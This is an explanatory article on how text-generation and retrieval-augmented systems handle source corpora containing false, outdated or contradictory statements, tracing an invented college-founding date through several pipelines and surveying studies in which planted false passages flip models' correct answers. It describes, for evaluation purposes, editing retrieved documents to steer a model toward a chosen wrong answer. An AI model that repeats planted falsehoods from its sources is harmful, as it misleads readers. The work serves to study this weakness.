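# Fact verification for generated text when the source corpus may contain misinformation

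## What do systems that rewrite facts from a corpus assume about that corpus?

Some text-generation systems take facts from a set of documents, the source corpus, and rewrite them as new prose. The result might be an updated encyclopaedia entry, a college description in the house style of a ranking guide, or a report on a user's question. In the related field of fact verification, programs take a claim, a single statement that a checker can mark true or false, and look for evidence that settles it.

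Researchers designed and tested most of the rewriting systems on the assumption that the documents are true and agree with one another. If the corpus contains misinformation, a system can work as designed and still output false statements.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Automatic Fact-Guided Sentence Modification* (Shah, Schuster and Barzilay, 2019) describes an early system of this kind, which rewrites one sentence at a time. The system takes a Wikipedia sentence and a short claim that conflicts with it, then changes the sentence as little as possible to make it agree with the claim. In one example, the sentence gives April 2012 as the release date of the film Rio 2, the claim gives April 2014, and the system changes the year in the sentence to 2014.

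*FRUIT* ("faithfully reflecting updated information in text"), by Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021), moved from single sentences to the introductions of whole articles. The system takes an old article and a set of newer evidence, which can include table rows as well as sentences, and produces an updated article. It has to determine which evidence contradicts the old text, which adds something useful, and which to ignore. Logan and colleagues built more than 170,000 cases by comparing snapshots of Wikipedia from different dates. They used as evidence whatever editors had added about the same subject to other Wikipedia articles between those dates.

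Two tasks from 2023 involve writing a new text instead of repairing an existing one. In *Expository Text Generation*, Balepur, Huang and Chang (2023) present a system that takes a topic, such as the name of a university, and a corpus of sentences about it. The system writes a short factual description in a style learned from other descriptions of the same kind. They tried it on colleges, medicines and the history of computer science.

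*Text Fact Transfer* (Balepur, Huang and Chang, 2023) describes the task of rewriting a text about one topic so that it states the matching facts about another topic in the same style. The system receives the original text, both topics and a corpus about the new topic. For example, it turns a sentence that places Joseph Stalin in the Communist Party into one that places Nelson Mandela in the ANC, and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged. Proposed uses include adapting old news stories to current events and reworking teaching materials for new subjects.

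Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a related, general-purpose method in which a model retrieves documents and then writes from them. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a well-known example, an agent that takes a prompt, searches the web in many steps and returns a synthesis. The agent assembles its corpus during the run instead of using one prepared in advance.

In every case, the facts are supposed to come from the documents and only the writing from the model. But a model also has parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its training alone. The designers of these tasks mostly wanted to exclude that knowledge. Logan and colleagues require the model to prefer the evidence whenever it conflicts with parametric knowledge. To keep remembered facts from helping, they tested only on edits that Wikipedians made after the model's training data cut-off.

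### Faithful and true

Suppose a corpus has five sentences about when Alder College, an invented example, was founded. Three give 1838, which is false, and two give 1836, which is true. Suppose also that a system receives only one of the false sentences, "Alder, a private college, dates from 1838." The college is in fact private. The system could then write any of the following.

| | True | False |
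|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Alder is a private college." | "Alder dates from 1838." |
| **Unfaithful** | "Alder dates from 1836." | "Alder dates from 1863." |

Generated text is faithful if it agrees with its source corpus, whether or not the corpus is right, and factual if it agrees with the world. West, Quirk and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Probing Factually Grounded Content Transfer with Factual Ablation*, though they usually call faithfulness "factual consistency".

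Other papers use "faithful" and "correct" differently. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a faithful citation as one that reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, separates faithfulness from correctness, but it defines a correct response as one that contains the expected benchmark answer.

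A generated sentence can be true but unfaithful to its source. If the system's only document wrongly gives 1838 and the model writes 1836, the sentence silently corrects the source. The model might produce the right date from parametric knowledge or by chance. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) builds a test protocol around such conflicts between a model's parametric knowledge and the text it retrieves. The correction helps the reader, but a faithfulness check will still flag it. Under the instructions for an automatic judge in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and contradicting the source is a failure. An editor who acted on that verdict would restore the wrong date, 1838.

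Researchers have disagreed for years about a milder version of this case. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people examine single-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They call content that is correct but absent from the source "factual hallucination". One article described the race for mayor of London without giving the year of the election, and the journalist's summary and one model's summary both added "2016". Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether such additions are acceptable, but favoured allowing them. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that they could improve summaries.

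Adding a missing year is very different from overruling the source, though. Maynez and colleagues would accept only additions that are "factual with respect to the document and the associated background knowledge". If the document gives 1838 as the founding date and background knowledge gives 1836, no date can meet both requirements.

Researchers usually measure faithfulness with natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one passage supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another. An NLI model can be right that the first passage supports the second even if the first is false.

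### Four things that can be wrong with a corpus

The simplest fault is a false statement, such as the 1838 date. The text looks the same whether the error is a typo or someone planted it deliberately.

An outdated statement was once true. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) attaches a time to every statement it evaluates, because the meaning of "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" depends on when it is said. Source documents are seldom dated this carefully. If a page correctly gives last year's enrolment at Alder, a system that restates the figure in the present tense introduces an error.

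Outdated statements also tend to turn into contradictions. Logan and colleagues show an example in which EDIT5, the model they built in 2021, had to update an article on the Indiana politician Holli Sullivan, who had left the state legislature to become secretary of state. EDIT5 added the new post at the end, with the wrong appointment date, but left the old post in the opening sentence. The resulting article contradicted itself, and anyone who later used it as a source would inherit the contradiction.

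Contradictions are a fault of the corpus as a whole, since each sentence may look fine alone. Usually at least one of the conflicting sentences is wrong, but sometimes neither is. For example, a college may have received its charter in one year and admitted its first students in another, so either year is defensible as its founding date.

Contradictions also make faithfulness ambiguous, because "faithful to the corpus" has a definite meaning on a given point only while the documents agree about it. Rashkin and colleagues define attribution, their near-equivalent of faithfulness, by a test in which the system supplies a statement *s* and some parts *P* of a corpus. The statement passes if an ordinary hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". The date 1838 passes if *P* is the three false sentences about Alder, and 1836 passes if *P* is the two true ones, so a system that chooses *P* can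 attribute either date to the same corpus. A hearer given all five sentences would probably affirm neither date.

The last fault is a set of true statements framed to mislead. Suppose Alder had two applicants last year and four this year. "Applications to Alder have doubled" is true, and a prospectus built from such sentences would pass a claim-by-claim check. In the ethics section of the expository generation paper, Balepur and colleagues worry that the system itself could introduce this kind of deception if somebody swapped in a rewriting component that makes deceptive claims out of true information. Slanted sources also need different treatment from false ones. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) lists bias and misinformation as separate problems. Its remedies for bias include balanced sources and more varied retrieval, while its remedies for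 misinformation include credibility assessment and outside fact-checking.

### The assumption in the papers' own words

The clearest statement is in the limitations section of the text fact transfer paper, where Balepur and colleagues assume that their corpora "are error-free and do not contain contradictions". They did not assess how any system would perform in a setting with misinformation. They say a system for that setting would need "the extra step of fact verification", which would make the task "more similar to its downstream use case". So they knew that they had studied a cleaner problem than the one users would have. Their assumption excludes false statements, contradictions and, on a fair reading, outdated statements. It does not exclude misleading framing, because a corpus can be misleading even if it is consistent and free of errors.

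The assumption is also built into the task definition, which describes the corpus as "ground truth information" about the new topic, and into one of the scores. The hallucination score counts words in the output that appear neither in the corpus nor in the original text, so it would not penalize a system for copying "1838" from a false sentence in the corpus. Two other scores compare the output with a reference answer and could catch the error if the reference had the right year. In actual use there is no reference answer, since having one would make the system unnecessary.

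In their paper on expository generation, Balepur and colleagues assume "accurate, consistent facts" and leave fact-checking to later studies. Logan and colleagues warn in their discussion of ethics that, "depending on the veracity of the external evidence", bad actors could abuse such systems to spread misinformation. Their task has no safeguard against this, since systems must follow the evidence over both the old article and the model's memory. Their annotators spent roughly 500 hours cleaning a test set of 914 cases by removing whatever the evidence did not support, but this work did not include checking whether the evidence was true.

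Rashkin and colleagues say explicitly that they avoid judging factuality. They write that "we assume the source is a reference" and leave it to an actual system to select trustworthy sources. West and colleagues, whose system continues a Wikipedia article using one outside document, describe that document as reliable. But for part of their test, they took 162 cases and changed a number or a date in both the document and the expected sentence, so that four trapped miners, for instance, became two. A model does well if it assigns the altered sentence a higher probability when given the altered document. This is a sensible test of faithfulness, but it rewards a model for following an invented fact.

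Shah and colleagues, who built the 2019 system, call a Wikipedia sentence "outdated" with respect to a claim if the two disagree and "updated" if they agree, regardless of which is newer or whether the claim is true. They relied on this definition when they also used the system to produce training data for fact-checking programs. They took 41,850 pairs in which a Wikipedia sentence refutes a claim and had the system rewrite each sentence to support the claim, using the same procedure that corrected the date of Rio 2. Fact-checking programs had learned to spot false claims from their phrasing alone, and training them on the same claim both supported and refuted was meant to make them use the evidence. Human raters scored how well the rewritten sentences agreed with their guiding claims on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 4.00 for the genuine updates and 3.98 for the sentences written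 to support refuted claims.

### Why start there

The assumption was defensible as a starting point, mainly because, as West and colleagues explain, checking a text against all the facts in the world is far harder than checking it against one document. Checking against one document was still an open problem in 2022, but it at least looked tractable.

A trusted corpus also makes errors easier to trace. If a system writes the wrong year from documents that all have the right one, the system introduced the error. If the documents are unreliable, the error could have come from them or from the system, so an experimenter who wants to improve the system's writing learns less from it.

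Models of the time often made errors even when their sources were good. Maynez and colleagues found content that the article did not support in more than 70% of the summaries they studied, and when the models added information that was not in the article, it was wrong over 90% of the time. Logan and colleagues checked 100 updates by the largest EDIT5 model and found that the evidence supported every new claim in only 50. With systems like these, requiring the model to follow its documents removed far more errors than it introduced.

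The assumption that the corpus is consistent did not always hold in the 2023 experiments, however, because not all the corpora came from Wikipedia. For expository generation, Balepur and colleagues collected sentences from the top five web pages for each search. They made two versions of every corpus, one with the reference description mixed in and one with the web sentences alone. On college descriptions, an NLI model judged that 2.3% of their system's sentences contradicted the reference in the first version and 43.7% in the second. Much of that increase may not be due to bad sources, since removing the reference also removes facts and makes the rest harder to find. But when a student traced the errors in 30 texts generated from web sentences alone, many came from an alternative version of the fact in the retrieved material, such as an old university ranking. Balepur and colleagues end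 that analysis by asking how fact verification could help to choose between such versions.

The assumption that sources are trustworthy is even less justified for tools that search the live web. When OpenAI released deep research in February 2025, the news site Futurism reported the company's admission that the agent struggled to separate "authoritative information from rumors". FutureSearch evaluated the tool that month and found that it frequently chose company blogs or spam sites over authoritative sources. Those findings concern a product that is now nearly two years old, but the assumption persists. *DenialRAG* (2026), a study of attacks on RAG systems, says standard deployments "generally assume that retrieved documents are trustworthy", even where the documents include public wiki edits or material from third parties.

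A typical retriever tests for relevance. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReliableRAG* that a passage can match a question closely in meaning and still be factually wrong. For the question of when Alder College began, the sentences giving 1838 are as relevant as the sentences giving 1836.

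## How does a false statement pass from the corpus into the finished text?

A false statement is easy to trace through ModQGA, a text fact transfer system that Balepur and colleagues built in 2023, because it works in separate steps and each produces a visible result. It finds the facts in a text about one topic, turns them into questions, answers the same questions about a new topic, and replaces the old facts with the answers. Its models are small and dated, with 0.8 billion parameters in total, but a 2025 system uses much of the same design.

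### Five sentences about Alder College

Suppose ModQGA starts from the sentence "Birch College is a private institution founded in 1901" and has to write the equivalent for Alder College. Birch, like Alder, does not exist. The corpus on Alder includes five sentences about its founding:

1. "Alder College was probably founded in 1838, an alumnus wrote in 1974."
2. "Alder, a private college, dates from 1838."
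3. "Alder College was founded in 1838."
4. "The trustees of Alder signed its charter in May 1836."
5. "Alder took in its first students in October 1836, a local farmer noted in his diary."

The alumnus misremembered. Whoever wrote sentences 2 and 3 copied the year from sentence 1 and left out "probably". Sentences 4 and 5, which give 1836, trace back to two independent records from people who were there at the time. So although 1838 appears in three sentences and 1836 in only two, 1838 rests on one person's mistake.

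### From Birch to Alder

ModQGA first gives each sentence of the text about Birch to BART, a language model that Balepur and colleagues trained on SQuAD, a public collection of reading-comprehension questions. BART produces questions, each paired with the phrase in the sentence that answers it, such as "When was Birch College founded?" and "1901". It samples ten times, so the same phrase can be paired with several questions. For example, "1901" might also be paired with "In what year did Birch College open?"

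The program then throws out any pair whose phrase does not occur in the original text. This guards only against made-up claims about Birch.

ModQGA adapts each question to the new topic by substituting the topic's name, as in "When was Alder College founded?" It also makes a generic version by keeping only the words that the old and new questions share, such as "When was College founded?" Balepur and colleagues noticed that a topic's name in the question made the retriever favour sentences containing that name, whether or not they were relevant. When they removed the generic questions in a test on descriptions of medicines, the share of output sentences that the reference text supported fell from 50% to 22%.

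No fact about Alder has entered the process yet. The questions would be the same whatever the corpus contained.

### What the retriever ranks

For each question, a retriever called Contriever picks the five most relevant sentences from the corpus. It converts the question and every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, and ranks the sentences by how closely their embeddings match the question's. In the college dataset, the average corpus has about 530 sentences, so this step discards nearly all of them.

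Embeddings reflect a text's subject and wording much more than its exact facts. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, measured this with 8,327 test passages, each paired with a near-copy that changed one fact (such as beryllium instead of magnesium) and a rewording that kept every fact. A small embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewording in 99.58% of cases. After training designed to reverse this, it still did so in 70.63%. The rewordings were at a disadvantage because they were on average about five times as long as the originals, and the model was not Contriever. Even so, a retriever of this type probably would not distinguish strongly between "founded in 1838" and "founded in 1836".

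The wording around the year matters more. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested several retrievers, including the version of Contriever that ModQGA uses. The retrievers gave higher scores to passages that were short, repeated the subject's name, spelled it exactly as the question did, or put the relevant part first.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined these advantages in 250 pairs of passages. One passage in each pair was short and repeated the name but lacked the answer, while the other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Contriever ranked the passage with the answer higher in only 0.8% of pairs. When the researchers added a false answer to the short passages, the retrievers ranked those above the passages with the true answer every time. This shows that a false passage can outrank a true one if its wording suits the retriever.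 It is not evidence that retrievers favour falsehoods as such, because the padding put the true passages at a large disadvantage.

Sentence 3 in the Alder corpus has the best wording for retrieval because it is short, opens with the college's full name, and uses the same verb as the question. The two true sentences call the college just "Alder" and never use the word "founded", so in a corpus of 530 sentences one or both could easily miss the top five. Suppose, generously, that all five sentences are retrieved.

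### Picking one span

A second model, BERT, then searches the retrieved sentences for the answer. Balepur and colleagues trained it on SQuAD to mark the words where an answer starts and ends. It also receives the phrase to be replaced, "1901", as a guide to how specific the answer should be. For example, if the old text described a college's location as "rural", the right replacement for Stanford is "suburban", although "California" and "Palo Alto" are also true.

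BERT learned to look for answers of the same kind as the guide it received. Each training guide was a known answer from SQuAD with every word replaced by one that tends to occur in similar contexts. If the guide is "1901", a bare year fits best.

Each candidate answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from position *i* to position *j*, and its score is the sum of two likelihoods:

$$\text{score}(i,j) = P_{\text{start}}(i) + P_{\text{end}}(j)$$

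ModQGA keeps the highest-scoring span within a length limit. The table shows invented scores for the question "When was Alder College founded?" Each likelihood is a share of a total of 1, divided among all the words in the five sentences, so the scores of these one-word spans add up to at most 2.

| Sentence | Span | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "…probably founded in 1838…" | 1838 | 0.30 |
| 2. "…dates from 1838" | 1838 | 0.16 |
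| 3. "Alder College was founded in 1838" | 1838 | 0.98 |
| 4. "…signed its charter in May 1836" | 1836 | 0.22 |
| 5. "…first students in October 1836…" | 1836 | 0.14 |

The span in sentence 3 scores highest because the sentence is worded like the question. A high score means that BERT has found words that look like the answer to this question. The score doesn't depend on who wrote the sentence, when, or whether they were right.

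The formula also does not include the number of sentences that agree. If sentences 1 and 2 were removed, 1836 would lead by two sentences to one, but sentence 3 would still win on this pattern of scores. If sentence 4 were changed to "Alder College was founded in 1836, when the trustees signed its charter", the true date might win instead. Rewording can change the result in either direction even when the evidence stays the same.

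When ModQGA combines answers across questions, it again takes the one with the highest score. Suppose the other question, "In what year did Alder College open?", matches the diary entry well and returns 1836 with a score of 0.85. Both questions came from "1901", so the program compares this score with the 0.98 for 1838, stores 1838 and discards 1836. Two different answers for the same blank are a fairly good sign of a conflict in the corpus, but the program only compares their scores.

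### What the blank leaves out

In the last step, the basic version of ModQGA replaces "Birch College" with "Alder College" and "1901" with "1838". The result is "Alder College is a private institution founded in 1838."

By this point the program has no record of where the year came from, because for each old phrase it stores the new phrase and a score, but not the source sentence. An editor who doubted the year would have to search the corpus again.

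Hedges and attributions rarely reach the finished text either. Balepur and colleagues limit an answer to twice the length of the phrase it replaces, which for a year means about two words. "About 1838" would just fit. Sentence 1 would need at least "probably founded in 1838" to keep its hedge, which is too long, and the alumnus and the year 1974 are even further from the date. So even if sentence 1 had been chosen, the output would have been the same statement, with no hedge or attribution.

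That statement takes its confident wording from the sentence about Birch. Whoever wrote "founded in 1901" there presumably had good grounds for not qualifying it, and ModQGA keeps the phrasing because that is its task. If the original text had read "founded, according to its charter, in 1901", the output would attribute the alumnus's mistake to Alder's charter.

False statements can also come from the original text. If BART had not produced a question for "1901", the year would have stayed in place and the finished text would have given Birch's founding date as Alder's.

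Balepur and colleagues also built a supervised version, in which a language model called LED writes the final text from the extracted answers and the whole corpus. LED could in principle override an extracted date, because its input includes the other sentences. But it learned the task from reference texts, with corpora that its designers assumed were correct, and nothing in its training rewarded it for weighing one source against another.

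### Paraphrasing and citing

IRP, the system from the expository generation paper by Balepur and colleagues, writes one sentence at a time, with no original text to fill in. For each sentence, it repeats three steps: imitate, retrieve and paraphrase. A GPT-2 model first drafts the sentence in the right style, with facts that may be entirely wrong, for instance "Alder College is a private institution founded in 1885." A retriever uses the draft as a search query to find the 15 most similar sentences in the corpus, and a BART model combines their facts into a new sentence in the style of the draft.

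The retriever has to ignore the draft's facts because they are unreliable. Balepur and colleagues achieved this by training it to predict where in a description a sentence belongs. Sentences about founding dates come near the start for every college, so the name and year don't help with that task, and the retriever learned to give them little weight. This is a sensible way to find sentences about founding dates, but it makes the search even less sensitive to the difference between 1836 and 1838.

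The paraphrasing model chooses between them after receiving all the retrieved sentences together. Repetition might affect its choice, though it doesn't affect ModQGA's maximum, and the wrong year appears more often than the right one in the Alder corpus.

Rival facts do cause errors in practice. The student who traced the errors in 30 of IRP's texts marked each fact that was absent from the reference text and chose between four causes:

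- The retrieved sentences contained an alternative version of the fact.
- The corpus did not contain the fact.
- The corpus contained the fact, but the retriever missed it.
- The retriever found the fact, but the paraphrasing model wrote something else.

Balepur and colleagues had saved the output of every step, so the student could recognize the first cause, which was behind many of the errors. In those cases, the retriever had found material on the right subject and the paraphrasing model had reproduced it, so improving either component at its own job would not have removed the error. The study was small, with one annotator, and counted any disagreement with the reference as an error, so the alternative figure could occasionally have been the better one.

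A reader would be unlikely to notice a false statement in the finished text. The reference description of Grand Valley State University gives 19,379 students and a campus of 1,391 acres. IRP, working only from web sentences, produced an otherwise nearly identical description with 16,851 students and 1,338 acres. Nothing in the text shows whether those figures are out of date, counted differently, or invented.

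EDIT5, the article-updating model by Logan and colleagues, comes closer to recording its sources. Before each new or changed sentence, it writes markers for the evidence it will use. With the Alder corpus as evidence, it might produce a marker for sentence 3 followed by "Alder College was founded in 1838." A reader who saw the marker could look up sentence 3 and ask where its author got the date.

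The markers were meant to make the model plan its content, however, and Logan and colleagues remove them before scoring the text. The markers also don't certify that a statement is true. In the training data, evidence counted as support for a new sentence if both mentioned the same newly added name or other entity. Human annotators later kept 84.5% of these labels, so the rule works quite well for identifying relevant evidence, but a marker could still correctly cite sentence 3 as the source of the wrong year.

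The markers let a person control the choice of evidence separately from the writing. In one experiment, Logan and colleagues used the reference answer to tell EDIT5 which sentences to change and which evidence to use. The share of the reference answer's entity words that EDIT5 reproduced rose from 53% to 65%. An editor who knew that sentences 2 and 3 were copies could use the markers to steer the model towards the charter.

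### A perfect score for a copied falsehood

The usual automatic measure of invention would not reveal any of this. The hallucination score in the text fact transfer paper, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), is:

$$\text{Halluc} = 100 \times \frac{\text{output tokens found in neither the corpus nor the original text}}{\text{all output tokens}}$$

Lower is better. "Alder College is a private institution founded in 1838" has nine words. Counting each as one token, and changing only the year, gives these scores:

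| Year written | Where the year occurs | True? | Halluc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | Sentences 1, 2 and 3 | No | 0% |
| 1836 | Sentences 4 and 5 | Yes | 0% |
| 1901 | The text about Birch | No | 0% |
| 1974 | Sentence 1, as the date of the alumnus's remark | No | 0% |
| 1863 | Nowhere | No | 11.1% |

The copied falsehood scores zero, the best possible result, and so does the truth. 1974 also scores zero, though no source gives it as the founding date, because the score checks only whether a word occurs, not what it refers to. It penalizes only the year that appears nowhere in the corpus. If sentences 4 and 5 were missing from the corpus and a model supplied 1836 from parametric knowledge, the correct date would score 11.1% and the false one would still score zero.

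The same problem occurs in published results. Balepur and colleagues included a baseline that outputs the original text unchanged, so a request for a description of one college returns a description of another. This baseline scores 0.00 on every dataset. They recognized that the score was automatic and excluded the baseline when marking the best results.

The basic version of ModQGA also scored 0.00 on descriptions of medicines, yet an NLI model classified only 50% of its sentences as supported by the reference text. Some of the other sentences may have been true, since the NLI model makes mistakes and a reference does not contain every fact. Even so, the zero is little evidence of accuracy, because this version takes everything except the name of the new topic from the corpus or the original text, which practically guarantees a score close to zero.

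Related measures have the same gap. The IRP paper counts words that do not appear in the corpus. Logan and colleagues count only names, dates and other entities, and a baseline that appends all the evidence to the old article gets a perfect score. These measures help catch statements the model made up, which was the main concern at the time, but they cannot catch false statements copied from the corpus.

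Few evaluations include anyone who would know, independently of the corpus, that a date was wrong. *Machines in the Margins* (2025), a systematic review of 51 papers on generating Wikipedia content automatically, found that researchers relied mainly on quantitative metrics and less often on ratings by non-experts.

### REPA and the move to large language models

*Writing Like the Best* (Liu and Chang, 2025) presents a successor called REPA. It replaces the specially trained components with prompts to a general language model, GPT-4 or LLaMA 3. Like ModQGA, REPA turns an example text into questions and swaps the topic's name. It then looks for answers in ten Bing results and three sentences from a fixed collection of facts, and writes a sentence modelled on the original. It repeats this for each sentence of the example, keeping a running summary to handle longer texts.

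REPA can also leave a question unanswered, which ModQGA could not. The language model gives each answer a probability of being correct, and REPA drops any answer below 0.7. Liu and Chang added this filter for questions that do not suit the new topic. For instance, their example text gives a Russian district's name in Chuvash, a regional language, but the new topic is a district with no Chuvash name. In a test with GPT-4 on Wikipedia introductions, removing the filter raised the share of sentences that contradicted the reference from 4.4% to 8.6%.

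It is much less clear that the filter would stop 1838. The model's instructions are to answer from the retrieved material, or to give a best guess if the material does not contain an answer. They do not include checking whether the sources agree or where they got their information. A model whose training had covered Alder's history might report low confidence in 1838, but for an obscure college it would have little besides the five sentences, and three of those give the same wrong year.

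REPA is also likely to omit the alumnus's "probably". Its writing prompt includes instructions to match the example's content and structure strictly and to "eliminate any unnecessary details". If the example states something about Birch without a hedge or attribution, the model would likely cut both.

In one of their demonstrations, Liu and Chang had REPA write a long text about Beyoncé using one about Taylor Swift as the example. Both texts use the same words to describe their subject as the highest-paid musician of 2016, and at most one of them can be right. The claim could have carried over from the example and passed through both the filter and the final rewriting.

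REPA did much better on ordinary web sources than simpler uses of the same model. In its college descriptions, 4.4% of sentences contradicted the reference, compared with 28.5% when GPT-4 received the example and the retrieved material in a single prompt. Liu and Chang had blocked the U.S. News site, the source of the references, so REPA had to find the facts elsewhere.

They also used a stricter hallucination score, which compares the output with the reference as well as the inputs. Their copying baseline, which changes only the topic's name, scored 16.4% on this measure for Wikipedia texts instead of an automatic zero. A score of this kind could penalize the wrong year 1838 copied from a source, but only if someone had already established the right year and put it in the reference.

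Liu and Chang did not test a deliberately false or contradictory corpus. They propose to study weak inputs next, namely poor or badly matched example texts. Other tests, such as Yigit-Sert's 2026 protocol, do use misleading documents, but they concern RAG more generally.

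## How do current models behave when their sources are false or disagree?

If a model reads a false document and then gives a wrong answer, the document may have misled it, or the model might have been wrong without it. Yigit-Sert separated these cases by first asking every question without documents, then tracking only the questions the model had answered correctly.

### Right answers that retrieval overturns

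Yigit-Sert randomly picked 100 questions with short factual answers from TruthfulQA, a public collection about common misconceptions. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 74 correctly without documents. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a much smaller Meta model from the same year, answered 49.

Both models then answered each question with three short passages in the prompt and instructions to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The correct passages were Wikipedia extracts that a search program found using both the question and its correct answer. LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote the false passages, under instructions to contradict the correct answer in a confident, encyclopaedic tone.

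The table shows how many right answers each model lost. The counts are calculated from the published rates. LLaMA's rates fit a total of 48 right answers, but Yigit-Sert reports 49.

| Passages | GPT-4o (74 right unaided) | LLaMA-3.1-8B (48 right unaided) |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 28 (37.8%) | 20 (41.7%) |
| Two correct, one false | 31 (41.9%) | 23 (47.9%) |
| One correct, two false | 34 (45.9%) | 28 (58.3%) |
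| Three false | 42 (56.8%) | 27 (56.3%) |

When given three false passages, GPT-4o lost more than half of its right answers. In one example, a model changed its answer for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion.

GPT-4o also lost 28 right answers when given three correct passages, so misinformation can't explain all 42 losses. Replacing the correct passages with false ones reduced its right answers by 14, or 19 percentage points.

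Yigit-Sert suggests that correct passages did some harm because the Wikipedia extracts, which nobody had checked by hand, were sometimes noisy or incomplete. The confidence ratings fit this explanation, since GPT-4o's wrong answers were mostly hedged when the passages were correct and mostly definite when they were false. Yigit-Sert rated each answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and the wrong answers averaged 1.607 points higher with false passages than with correct ones. Since no average can exceed 2, the 28 wrong answers with correct passages must have averaged below 0.4, so at least 17 of them were hedged.

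The sample is too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. If seven answers had changed between right and wrong, the gap in accuracy between correct and false passages would have halved. But GPT-4o's accuracy did vary significantly with the passages across all 100 questions (p = 0.004), so the decline itself is probably real.

In October 2026, Zhou, Chen and colleagues published *RAG-Stress*, a larger test of newer models. They edited one statement in a passage so that it supported a specific wrong answer, such as the video game Uncharted instead of Tomb Raider. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the passage switched to that wrong answer. Unlike Yigit-Sert's measure, their count excludes answers that only became vague.

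They also varied the instructions. One prompt told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the other let the model's own knowledge override them. The table covers questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and gives the share of right answers that switched, averaged over three positions of the edited statement.

| System | Told to trust the documents | Allowed to override them |
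|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 6% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (average) | 37% | 25% |
| Four agents trained to search (average) | 48% | 38% |

GPT-5.6 did far better in Zhou and colleagues' test than GPT-4o did in Yigit-Sert's, but the tests also differed. Zhou and colleagues used other questions and a single edited statement, and they counted fewer outcomes as failures. Their results are more useful for comparing the two prompts. GPT-5.6 adopted the planted answer more than twice as often when the prompt told it to trust the documents. The same happened on English medical exam questions, where the rate was 21% with that prompt and 10% with the other.

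Most rewriting systems from 2019 to 2023 were designed to trust their documents. A model that defers to its documents should correct more of its own mistakes when the documents are right. Zhou and colleagues tested this separately on 500 questions with two small models. The stricter prompt raised the rate of harmful switches by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points, and they found no clear gain in corrections.

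The agents trained to search did worst, which is worrying for tools that assemble their own corpus. They also differ from the other models in ways besides this training, so the comparison doesn't show that the training caused their poor performance.

Some earlier models were harder to mislead, at least about numbers. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with a different one and checked whether the model followed the passage or gave the answer it had memorized in training. The model tended to follow the passage when the answer was a person, place or organization, but to give the memorized answer when it was a date or other number.

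When Longpre and colleagues replaced a number with a word, so that the passage made no sense, the model gave the memorized answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data, but seldom on less familiar ones. They concluded that such models might partly resist obviously false answers. That resistance would help little with a plausible error such as 1838.

### Turning false facts into prose

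Rewriting differs from question answering because the model's whole job is to state what its input contains. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested a task closer to text fact transfer in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. They gave nine open-weight models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak topics and asked for a few natural sentences stating those facts. For each true list, they made a false version by replacing names, places or dates with others of the same type.

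Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, then scored the sentences for faithfulness to the input on a scale of 1 to 5. Texts from true lists averaged 4.49 and texts from false lists 4.44. For the largest models, the averages were 4.94 and 4.92. A high score on a false list means the model that wrote the text reproduced the falsehoods almost intact.

The models had only a limited ability to recognize false lists, and recognizing one made almost no difference to whether they repeated its claims. When Kochelka and colleagues asked them to classify each list as true, false or fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, against 33% for guessing. But even on lists that the largest models themselves classified as false, their texts scored 4.92 for faithfulness.

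There were a few exceptions. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. Both false dates were glaring numerical errors, as in the 2021 experiments.

The gap between true and false lists is small with either judge model, but its size varies. It was 0.049 points when Kimi K3 scored the texts and 0.177 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored the same texts. Kochelka and colleagues trusted Kimi K3 because it agreed much better with human ratings.

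Adding an instruction to treat the input as authoritative also had hardly any effect, since the models already did so. They had only one source, however, and conflicting documents might at least alert a model that something was wrong.

### When the documents disagree

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response to a disagreement depends on its cause. They used 458 queries, running most through Google Search and taking web passages for the rest from an earlier dataset. Experts classified how the results for each query related to one another. The table includes the share of cases in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, responded appropriately to a standard prompt in "thinking" mode.

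| How the results relate | Queries | Appropriate response | Gemini's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 161 | Give one clear answer | 78.4% |
| They differ but are compatible | 115 | Combine them | 83.3% |
| They report conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% |
| Some are outdated | 62 | Use the latest | 74.2% (with the row below) |
| Some are false | 5 | Disregard the false ones | 74.2% (with the row above) |

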